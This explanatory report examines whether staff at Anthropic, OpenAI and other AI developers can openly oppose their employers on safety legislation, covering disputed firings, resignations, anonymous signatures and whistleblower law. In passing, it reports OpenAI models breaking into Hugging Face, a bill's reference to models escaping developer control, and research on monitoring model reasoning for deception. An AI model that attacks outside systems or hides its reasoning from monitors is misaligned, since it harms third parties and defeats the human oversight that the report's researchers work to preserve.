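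Anthropic's staff had an opportunity to disagree with their company about a specific bill when Politico published the company's draft on 16 October. The draft would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

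Under the draft, a court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm to the developer and its users but, as Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out, not the harm of leaving the model available. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours, but they could certify themselves and take payment from the company they were checking. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Hashim added that the Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators or for what counted as a safe model.

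An Anthropic spokesperson first defended the draft bill, saying it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" and reflected proposals the company had been making since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Within days, Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, published a longer and more conciliatory reply.

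Cimino said Anthropic had shared the text with only a few congressional offices, and that the text left out some ideas the company was still working on. The damage thresholds came from California law, but he thought it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. He promised to change the preemption section so that states would clearly keep a role in areas such as standards for evaluators. He said courts were needed to guard against abuse of the power to block models, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government could never use it.

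The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that these concessions did not address the main problem, because a government facing an irreversible danger has to stop the model before arguing in court.

The critics named by Hashim, Mowshowitz or Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, were advocates, lawyers and writers, and none worked at Anthropic. Many Anthropic employees had spent their own money that year on candidates who wanted strict rules, and dozens had funded Bores, who criticised the draft bill. Some employees probably disliked it too, but no current employee is known to have objected publicly.

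Staff may have stayed silent out of fear, but there are other plausible reasons. They may have complained internally, where they could expect to be heard. They may have trusted the policy team to fix the text, and after Cimino's reply there was less to object to. Some may have thought a modest federal bill was the most Congress would pass.

A general fear of criticising the company seems the weakest of these explanations. In September Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", a far graver charge than calling a draft bill too weak. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to Fortune (2026), but they were only two, and others may have judged the risk of speaking out differently.

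Whatever employees did in private, outside criticism was enough to make Anthropic revise its position. At OpenAI the known pressure had come from staff.

### Who was free to disagree

The treatment of the named critics at OpenAI is evidence against the claim that AI companies generally suppress dissent over safety bills. Wolfe disparaged the super PAC in June, and Fearn still listed him as an employee in mid-July, after his donation to the super PAC's opponents had become public. Jain and Gao appeared in the July statement with their OpenAI job titles, and Gao had given $7,000 each to Bores and Wiener. When Mission Local asked about the donations in August, OpenAI repeated that employees were free to take part in politics.

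No account of the donations reports that anyone was warned, demoted or dismissed for making them. In October, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) described the disputed firings of people who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, which is separate from the donations.

Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, told Fearn that the donations suggested OpenAI's employees felt able to "criticize and even flatly oppose the actions of their leaders". Her opinion carries some weight because OpenAI had subpoenaed her organisation less than a year earlier, so she had little reason to flatter the company.

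The people who dissent openly probably have the least to fear. Zhao Li, who studies corporate political activity at New York University, told Mission Local that these employees have talent that is hard to replace, strong opinions, money to give and "presumably have job security". A recruiter or a junior engineer on a work visa is in a weaker position. Of OpenAI's thousands of employees, fewer than 20 gave directly to either Bores or Wiener, by Mission Local's count. Most of the others probably didn't want to donate, but the filings don't show whether any were afraid to.

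The donors were also opposing Brockman's private spending, which OpenAI had disowned. By June the company was praising the RAISE Act, so an employee who donated to the act's author was closer to OpenAI's stated position than Brockman, its president, was. Criticising a bill while the company is lobbying for it is a harder test of open dissent. OpenAI staff did this in the spring over the Illinois liability bill, but only internally, and the employee who told Transformer about their complaints spoke anonymously.

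## Firings and resignations: what the disputed cases show

No account of the 2026 donations describes an employee losing a job for donating. But since 2024 OpenAI has fired at least five safety or policy staff who reject the reasons it gave, and other researchers have left OpenAI and Anthropic in protest.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He worked on its superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Most of what the public knows about the dismissal comes from an interview he later gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

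He says he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI did too little to protect its research secrets and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from foreign spies, especially Chinese ones. By his account, he sent the memo to the board after a major security incident, and the human resources department officially warned him for this and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

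The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential material. According to Silicon UK, the firings followed an internal investigation, but it was not clear what the two had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner says the alleged leak in his case was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, after removing the confidential parts. He says the only secret OpenAI identified in it was a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027 or 2028, a timetable his team had already stated publicly. The company also called him unforthcoming because he could not remember who had received the document, and objected that he had told a think tank and a friend that he expected such AI to become a government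 project.

Aschenbrenner's evidence of motive is unusually direct. He says OpenAI told him that he would have been warned instead of fired if not for the security memo. He also says that before firing him, the company questioned him about his team's loyalty and about his conduct in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman. He had refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign. OpenAI later told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. That denial is wrong if someone at the company did make the remark about the memo, but the only public evidence of the remark is Aschenbrenner's own account.

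He doesn't deny sharing the document. The dispute is over whether it contained anything secret, and whether OpenAI would have punished a colleague who shared the same document but hadn't already annoyed management. He says several dozen former colleagues confirmed that discussions like his were normal.

Aschenbrenner does not connect his firing to SB 1047, which OpenAI had not yet publicly opposed. The complaint about the think tank is the most relevant to this dispute because, if he reports it accurately, OpenAI counted his conversations about policy as part of its case for firing him.

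### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that she had opposed the company's decision to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. She had also warned that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough.

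OpenAI's reason for firing the policy executive was reportedly a male colleague's accusation of sex discrimination, not a breach of confidentiality (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI policy exec who opposed chatbot’s “adult mode” reportedly fired*). She told the Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false".

The public evidence that OpenAI fired her for her views on adult mode is that she expressed them before she was fired. That is weak evidence, because someone who argues with management can also be the subject of a genuine complaint. If the complaint was sound, OpenAI had enough reason to act, whatever its executives thought of her. Even if the complaint was unfounded, someone would still have to show that the people who fired her knew this or didn't care. Her personnel file might help answer both questions, but OpenAI has good reasons to keep such files private, including the interests of the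 man who complained.

Beiermeister was arguing about a product, and the reports mention no bill. Campaigners linked her firing to legislation afterwards. Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* cited it as a reason for Congress not to override state laws. The statement described her warnings but left out the discrimination complaint, which made the case look much simpler than it was.

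### Three safety researchers and the evaluator METR

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, to examine that incident independently. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, studied internal records and published a report in late August that revealed the scale of the attack, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

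*OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports CNBC's finding that all three had also posted on X in September, either asking AI companies to slow down or drawing attention to safety problems. By then, many of their colleagues held similar views. Wang had coined the word "pacing" for a deliberate slowdown, and 394 OpenAI employees, including the company's chief scientist, had signed the July statement that borrowed it. This makes it less likely that OpenAI fired the three simply for holding that view.

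Another part of their work was more awkward for the company. Advanced models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a program can check it for signs of deception. Researchers call this monitorability, and it gets worse if a model does more of its thinking in a form nobody can read. Korbak had studied why OpenAI's Astra models were harder to monitor, and Balesni was trying to get rival companies to agree on limits. On 1 September, The Information drew on a leak to report on a technique behind Astra that raised the same concern.

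#### What OpenAI alleged

In its first statement, OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It also described a pattern of misconduct. The Journal's sources said the three had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026).

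OpenAI later told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests this work was at least part of the complaint. When TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken, OpenAI did not answer directly.

#### What each researcher said

Korbak says the head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. He says a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Forlini quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." He says nobody told him which message was the problem.

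Balesni gives a similar account. He says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He called the firing "pretextual" and invited the company to send the three any specific concerns in writing.

Wang says OpenAI told her that she had opened an executive's email. The company had given her access to that inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department never did. Her inbox and the executive's appeared as one on her screen. She says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

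Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their defence together on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They deny that they were The Information's source and say the story damaged their own work on limits across the industry. They also mention a rumour inside OpenAI about a shared board-level memo, which they say the company never put to them.

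Wang's account should be the easiest to check, because if she is right, there is a dated request to the IT department and a dated message to the executive. It would be strange to fire someone for an accident she reported herself, so either OpenAI knows something worse about her or the reason it gave was an excuse.

According to the letter, Balesni worked in discussion with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before he shared anything. So he did send material outside the company, much as Aschenbrenner had, and the dispute is over whether he removed enough and had permission. The executives he dealt with could settle whether he had permission.

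The disagreement over Korbak may come down to what the rules were. OpenAI says the three violated "clear policies". The letter describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented, with internal policies still "being developed in real time". Both accounts may be honest, since a company writing its rules during an emergency may come to regard something as forbidden that an engineer had good reason to think was allowed a few weeks earlier. But that would justify a warning better than a firing. METR presumably knows what Korbak sent it, but it declined to comment to NPR. It also depends on OpenAI for access to models and records, which gives it a reason to stay out of the dispute.

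#### The charge of a chilled culture

Most of the letter is about the people who still work at OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues write that the way the company handled and explained the firings has made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They argue that employees have to guess what is allowed if conduct that was normal in September can end a career in October.

They asked OpenAI to do three things:

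- keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, and not use the firings as a pretext for dropping METR
- preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models
- reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and state clearly how they may work with outside safety groups

Their evidence of fear is second-hand, and they have an interest in presenting their dismissals as a danger to everyone, but they know the people involved. They also admit in the letter that they could disagree openly and raise safety concerns until the week of the firings, which helps OpenAI's case. Wang was harsher in her own posts, writing that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances".

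#### OpenAI's denial

An unnamed research leader at OpenAI had already written to staff on 7 October, praising the three researchers' work and stating that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The leader added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." On 9 October the company replied publicly, accusing the three of a "significant breach of trust" and saying it could not do its work without "a high degree of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

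OpenAI also said that it agreed with the letter's recommendations and still intended to bring in outside evaluators. This makes it less likely that the company fired the three for their opinions, since it says it shares them. But the statement doesn't address Korbak and Balesni's complaint that OpenAI punished them for acting on those opinions with outsiders.

Critics point to the timing of the firings. On 12 September Altman endorsed giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". Near the end of the month Greg Brockman signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch and two co-authors, who help whistleblowers in the industry, point out that the firings came two days later. They argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly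 fired people for sharing it. They add that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept another incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it.

That record gives OpenAI a plausible motive for wanting fewer people to talk to outsiders, but the dates fit an innocent explanation about as well. A company about to give evaluators much more access has good reason to be strict about who sends them what. The leak to The Information had also been published a month earlier, and an investigation prompted by it could easily have lasted until the end of September.

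Other critics described the three researchers as whistleblowers on the day the news broke. One campaigner, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026), said Altman was "allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe". The label "whistleblowers" doesn't fit the researchers' own account very well, because they deny leaking anything and say their outside contacts were part of their jobs.

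OpenAI's policy on raising concerns protects good-faith reports of danger. Sending technical details to a nonprofit evaluator during a joint investigation may not count as such a report, so the policy may not protect a researcher who does it.

By 11 October, Bot Mutiny knew of no outside review that had tested either side's account, and OpenAI had not disclosed what information it accused the three of mishandling. Twenty House Democrats then wrote to Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and keep the company's pause on its models until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Their letter put political pressure on OpenAI but did not establish the reasons for the firings.

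### Leaving in protest

Jacob Coxon had announced his resignation from Anthropic on 7 September, three weeks before the firings. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not understood how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff did understand but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

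Two Anthropic team leaders supported much of this and kept their jobs, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing models, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

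Their posts are better evidence of Anthropic's tolerance than Coxon's post is, because he was already leaving and they still had jobs to lose. But they are also senior specialists whom Anthropic would struggle to replace, and their criticism was partly of the whole industry, which Anthropic's own leaders have often described as dangerous.

Executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, since more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time. This addresses only part of Coxon's case, because he was complaining about a race between companies, which well-behaved models would not end. Some executives at the top AI companies called for a slowdown that month, after his resignation had drawn lawmakers' attention.

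David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports (2026). It addressed the complaint without attacking Robinson. His criticism is harder to dismiss because OpenAI uses those reports to tell the public what it has found about the dangers of its models.

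Coxon had asked researchers to consider either leaving or demanding different conditions. Yoshua Bengio went further in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October, the same day as the fired researchers' letter.

Resigning has a drawback for anyone who hopes employees will influence legislation. Someone who quits can speak more freely, as Saunders and Kokotajlo did over SB 1047, but their inside knowledge soon goes out of date. The colleagues who remain also have one fewer ally when they object to the company's lobbying. If enough people took Bengio's advice, there could be less dissent inside a company even if it had not silenced anyone.

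Coxon and Robinson chose to resign, so their departures were not retaliation. The resignations could have been evidence of pressure if either had described being punished or threatened for raising concerns, but the complaints reported here are about how the companies build AI.

### Links to safety bills

None of these accounts connects a firing or resignation to support for a safety bill. The letter by Korbak and colleagues mentions no bill. Beiermeister objected to a product, and Coxon objected to a race. Aschenbrenner discussed policy with a think tank, but not a proposed law. Joshua Achiam, who criticised OpenAI's subpoenas during the fight over SB 53, stayed at the company and moved to a different job there four months later.

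These cases are poor evidence that frontier developers fire people for backing safety bills. They are better evidence that safety staff risk being fired for sharing information or pressing an unwelcome point inside the company. An employee deciding whether to sign a letter to a governor might not separate the two risks so clearly, especially after seeing a security guard escort a colleague out.

The October firings matter to the bills because several of the federal proposals depend on outside evaluators, who need employees like Korbak to explain what the evaluators are looking at. If those employees become afraid to write an email, auditors would learn less even if the company complied with an audit law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that for now the companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

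### Why a confidentiality breach hides the motive

Suppose two researchers each send an evaluator a document containing one paragraph that nobody has cleared. One has spent the month criticising management and the other has not. The company fires only the critic, citing the breach. The breach is real, but it doesn't explain why the company kept the other researcher, who did the same thing.

To find the motive, an outsider would need to know how the company treated the other researcher. That information is nearly always private, and a company that employs people at will may never have to produce it.

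Safety researchers are especially vulnerable to being fired on a pretext, because their work requires constant contact with evaluators, academics and rival companies, often under rules that change from month to month. Anyone who searches a year of their messages will probably find something that breaks a policy. Aschenbrenner says this happened to him, and that the worst thing the search found was a document from six months earlier. But safety staff also handle some of a company's most sensitive material and may feel a moral duty to share it, so an employer that watches them closely is not necessarily looking for a pretext.

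Both sides also have trouble proving their case in public. OpenAI can't describe exactly what someone leaked without publishing it again, and it may have to protect the privacy of other employees. It would have said roughly what it said in October whether or not it was being honest. The researchers have a similar problem, because the best proof that Korbak's messages to METR were harmless would be the messages themselves, and releasing them could be a new breach.

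Managers who fire a researcher may not fully know their own reasons. A manager who already finds a researcher difficult will tend to see a careless email as disloyal, and may sincerely believe the email was the only reason for the firing.

Some records would still narrow the question considerably, and the most useful would probably show when and why OpenAI began its investigation. The company's account would be stronger if the inquiry started with The Information's story and led to these three employees, while theirs would be stronger if it started with them and then looked for a violation. Other useful records include the written rules on sharing with METR that applied in August, any approval that Korbak's and Balesni's managers gave, and how OpenAI dealt with other staff who broke the same rules.

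An outside reviewer could read all of this in confidence and publish only a conclusion. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies the three addressed their letter to, could commission such a review.

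## Anonymous signatures, surveys and research on retaliation: how much fear can be measured

The researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Testing such a claim requires counting people who keep quiet, and the easiest figure to find is the share of an open letter's signers who withhold their names.

### How many signers hid their names

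Six of the 13 people who signed the Right to Warn letter in June 2024 did so anonymously, according to The Hill. The letter gave a reason: "Some of us reasonably fear various forms of retaliation." All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, as did two who had left. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed openly.

In early 2026 organisers from outside the AI companies published "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter for Google and OpenAI employees to sign that urged both companies to refuse certain military uses of their models. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and about half were anonymous. The total later approached a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, so the final share of anonymous signatures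 may have been different.

The July statement on slowing AI development had a lower share of anonymous signatories. In a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from 28 July 2026, 267 of the 1,134 signatories are anonymous. The list also gives each anonymous signatory's employer, so readers can compare the companies.

| Letter | Signers | Anonymous | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | 13 | 6 | 46% |
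| We Will Not Be Divided, early 2026 | over 450 | about half | about 50% |
| Pacing the Frontier, 28 July 2026 | 1,134 | 267 | 24% |
| Anthropic staff | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI staff | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Google staff | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Meta staff | 62 | 11 | 18% |

The last four rows are part of the Pacing the Frontier total. The remaining 18 signers, three of them anonymous, worked elsewhere.

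The 2024 letter supporting SB 1047 would be the most useful comparison because several employers opposed that bill, but Tech.co did not report how many people signed the letter anonymously.

### Why the shares are a poor measure of fear

The share of anonymous signers roughly halved between the start of 2026 and July, but fear did not necessarily halve too, because the mix of companies explains roughly a third of the drop. Google staff made up nearly nine-tenths of the early signers of We Will Not Be Divided, and they hid their names most often in July. If the July signers had come from Google and OpenAI in the same proportions as those early signers, about 33 per cent of them would have been anonymous instead of 24.

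The employers' attitudes also differed. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the July statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The public list of signatories opens with chief scientists and founders, and Anthropic's chief executive is seventh. A junior researcher at either company could see from this that signing was safe.

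Fifty-eight people at OpenAI and 128 at Anthropic signed anonymously even though they agreed with their bosses, so few of them can have feared punishment from their employer. Some probably dislike publicity, or worry about strangers online or a future employer who disagrees. Because even a letter that management supports will have some anonymous signers, the raw share of them on any letter overstates fear of the employer.

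The share of signatures that are anonymous can also understate fear, because it leaves out people who were too frightened to sign at all. Suppose 100 people at each of two companies agree with a letter. At the first company, ten are afraid and sign anonymously, while the other 90 use their names. At the second, 60 are afraid, of whom five sign anonymously and 55 don't sign, while the other 40 use their names. The anonymous share is 10 per cent at the first company and about 11 per cent at the second, although six times as many people at the second are afraid.

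Meta may be a real case of this. Mark Zuckerberg was arguing against the statement's message, so his staff had the most reason to hide their names, but they hid them about as rarely as OpenAI's staff did. Perhaps they felt safe because Meta's chief scientist had signed. Or the nervous ones may not have signed at all, since only 62 people from a very large company did.

Google's 35 per cent is harder to dismiss, because it differs too much from OpenAI's figure to be chance. One plausible cause is the contracts at Google DeepMind that forbid criticism of the company. Wilkins reports that one employee there thought the public "deserves to know" about possible harms but would say so only anonymously. But Swante Scholz of Google signed the July statement by name, with a comment that began, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". The list doesn't show whether Scholz works at DeepMind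 or ever agreed to such a contract.

Signers may also fear someone other than their employer. We Will Not Be Divided opposed demands from the Pentagon, which had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing them. Altman told his staff that OpenAI would draw the same lines as Anthropic. An OpenAI employee who signed anonymously could have been hiding their name from the government, especially if they were not an American citizen.

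Employees on work visas risk more in a dispute with their employer, because if they lose their job they may also have to leave the country. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "powerful deterrent" that the federal bill of that name would leave in place. None of the letters recorded who held a visa. One Anthropic employee, Christian Ryan, identified himself as a foreign national in a named comment on the July statement, but many foreign nationals have permanent residence and don't depend on their employer to stay.

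The share of anonymous signatures can also depend on how the organisers designed the letter. Fortune (2025) reported that more than a thousand Amazon employees signed a 2025 letter warning about the company's approach to AI, and that none of their names appeared on it. The organisers chose to withhold every name, so the letter does not show how many signatories would have asked for anonymity. Amazon had also just announced about 14,000 job cuts, which gave its staff a reason to be cautious whatever the company thought of the letter.

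Finally, the July figures are out of date for OpenAI. The 18 per cent was measured before the company fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which is supposed to have frightened people. All three had signed under their own names two months before they were fired, but hundreds of colleagues did the same and kept their jobs, so the signatures are unlikely to have caused the firings.

### What surveys of staff can add

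A Movchan Agency study, summarised in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), found that 82 per cent of the AI workers it surveyed had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54 per cent had done so more than once. When asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear that the industry would blacklist them and 40 per cent mentioned fear of losing equity.

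A figure like 82 per cent means little unless readers know whom Movchan asked and how it found them. "AI workers" could mean researchers at Anthropic or people adding a chatbot to a shop's website. The survey question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so someone who doubted a sales demonstration and said nothing would count.

Such silence may not be unusual. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees in fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. They found that 85 per cent had at least once felt unable to raise a concern with a boss, most often because they feared that others would see them negatively. The sample was small and not random, but it suggests that most professionals have kept a concern from a boss at some point. The AI result would be more worrying if the rate were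 much higher than in other industries, or if the silence concerned serious dangers.

The reasons given in the Movchan survey are more specific to the AI industry. Few office workers have enough unvested equity to worry about losing it, and blacklisting is easier to imagine in an industry with only a handful of leading employers. Both fears are consistent with what is known about how these companies pay and recruit.

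Movchan also found that 72 per cent would personally support a memorandum to pause AI capabilities. Support in a private survey is a poor guide to what people will do in public. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 26 samples covering 18,781 people and found that personal and workplace factors were more strongly related to people's stated intention to report wrongdoing than to actual reporting.

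The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and Coventry University are running a better-targeted survey, which asks staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta whether they know how to raise concerns and what stops them. A university ethics board approved the design, and AIWI plans to publish the findings.

The survey has to verify that respondents work at these companies without identifying them. It uses trivia that only insiders should know, controlled access to the form, and checks for inconsistent answers. The invitation promises "no metadata collection", but in the FAQ the team says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. There may be a harmless technical explanation, but a nervous employee who noticed the contradiction might close the page.

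The people who answer will also be unrepresentative. A whistleblower-support group is likely to hear from people who already have concerns, and the most frightened may not trust any survey. The organisers say they won't compare companies, which removes one incentive to exaggerate, but the results may therefore not show whether OpenAI's staff are more afraid than Anthropic's.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested a method that protects respondents even if someone reads their answers. They surveyed workers by phone at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. For some workers, the system recorded a random portion of "no" answers as "yes". A manager who saw a "yes" could not tell whether the worker had complained, but the researchers knew how often the system changed an answer, so they could correct for it.

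If the system turns 20 per cent of the "no" answers into "yes", and 36 per cent of the final answers are "yes", the true rate is (36 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20), or 20 per cent. In the Bangladeshi study, this protection raised reports of physical harassment from 1.5 per cent to nearly 6 per cent, and reports of threatening behaviour from about 10 per cent to 14 per cent. Removing information about a worker's team alone made no significant difference.

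AI researchers are much richer and harder to replace than garment workers, so the size of the effect may differ for them. The problem the method solves also exists at AI companies, where a small safety team may have only three members who could have written a given answer. The result also suggests that an ordinary anonymous survey can miss most of what people are afraid to report.

Transformer reports that an AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after a campaign that asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblower channels. The Information also reports the letter but describes the campaign as a call for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Neither names the company, so its side of the story is missing. It may have objected to how AIWI contacted its staff. If it wanted to stop them from answering, the letter would be direct evidence of a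 company discouraging speech, although about reporting channels and not about a bill.

OpenAI introduced its anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024. Two months later, four of its employees signed the Right to Warn letter anonymously, so a company-run hotline was evidently not enough for them. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing how many people use their hotlines and where those people work a year later. These figures would be a better test of trust than the wording of the policy.

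AIWI also documented six named whistleblowers from frontier AI and big technology companies over several years, and 16 cases of insiders going to journalists anonymously between March 2025 and February 2026. It concludes that anonymous reporting is "far outpacing public disclosure". However, the two counts cover different periods and depend on which stories journalists published. People who pass on confidential material also have an obvious reason to stay anonymous that people giving an opinion about a bill don't have.

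### What happened to people who spoke up in other industries

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 per cent of them. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

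The 82 per cent figure is based on employees' own accounts from cases that grew into public scandals, so it leaves out workers whose managers quietly fixed the problem. Accusing a company of fraud also threatens it far more than backing a bill does, which makes the figure a poor estimate of the risk to someone who signs a letter to a governor.

Surveys cover a wider range of cases, but their results are unstable. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's surveys, the share of American workers reporting misconduct who said they then suffered retaliation rose from 44 per cent in 2017 to 79 per cent in 2020. Workplaces probably did not become that much harsher in three years. The results depend heavily on whether a survey counts only dismissals or also counts being snubbed by a manager.

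Highly paid AI researchers have some protection that most of these workers lacked. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler signed the Right to Warn letter by name as former OpenAI employees, and both names appear among Anthropic's staff on the July 2026 list. Nanda was still at Google. Signing evidently did not shut them out of the industry, which is some evidence against the fear of blacklisting. But all three are accomplished specialists, and Anthropic may be unusually willing to hire OpenAI's critics. A recruiter or policy analyst who had signed might have had more trouble.

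AI company employees also have more to lose than a typical office worker because of their unvested shares, even if another company would hire them the next day.

Research on employers' political pressure is more relevant to safety bills. Hertel-Fernandez surveyed American managers and workers for *Politics at Work* (2018) and found that about a quarter of workers had received political messages from their employers. Most of these messages offered encouragement or information, but a minority of recipients described warnings about lost jobs. Such messages push workers to support the company's side, which is different from punishing them for opposing it. No similar warning to staff at a frontier developer has become public, and OpenAI told its employees in 2024 that they could sign a petition for SB 1047.

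### Whether punishing one person silences others

Sayidali and two colleagues, all supporters of AI whistleblowers, argue that because retaliation is so hard to prove, a case like that of the policy executive OpenAI fired in January 2026 serves as a warning to the remaining staff. This is plausible, since co-workers have to guess at the reason for the firing and a cautious person will assume the worst. But the three did not measure whether anyone at OpenAI became quieter.

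Union campaigns provide some of the closest evidence. Ferguson (2008), in *The Eyes of the Needles*, followed more than 22,000 American organising drives from 1999 to 2004. Drives were 30 per cent less likely to end in a first contract when someone charged the employer with an unfair labour practice, such as firing or threatening union supporters. Ferguson tried to account for such charges being more common where employers are already hostile.

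Union campaigns tend to fail where employers are accused of unfair treatment, but workers' fear is only one possible reason. An employer that breaks labour law may also be better at delaying negotiations. A union drive also needs majority support, while a letter about a bill can matter with 37 signatures, so even if a firing scared off half of the potential signers at an AI company, the rest could still be heard.

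In July, 272 of the 330 OpenAI employees on the list used their names. If staff published a similar statement today, with the same support from management, a sharp fall in the number of signatures or in the share of named ones would be the first numerical evidence that the October firings had frightened people. The total would matter more, because the most frightened employees would not sign at all.

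## Whistleblower laws: protection for employees who report a danger

Employees who fear being fired have more reason to speak up if a court is likely to reverse the firing. Whistleblower laws can make a reversal more likely, but most protect only certain workers who report certain problems to certain people.

### What a whistleblower has to prove

Suppose an engineer finds that an unreleased model can give expert help in making a nerve agent, tells someone, and loses the job a month later. The engineer's chances in court depend on six questions:

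1. Does the law cover this worker? Some laws cover everyone who works for a company, including contractors. Others cover only employees, or only people in particular roles.
2. Does it cover this problem? Most American laws protect reports that an employer broke the law. Fewer protect reports of a danger that is legal.
3. Did the engineer tell the right person? Laws usually list the acceptable recipients, such as a regulator or a manager, and rarely include journalists.
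4. What did the engineer believe? A reasonable belief is usually enough, even if it turns out to be wrong.
5. Did the report lead to the firing?
6. What can the court order? It may be able to restore the job, or award lost pay, damages and legal costs.

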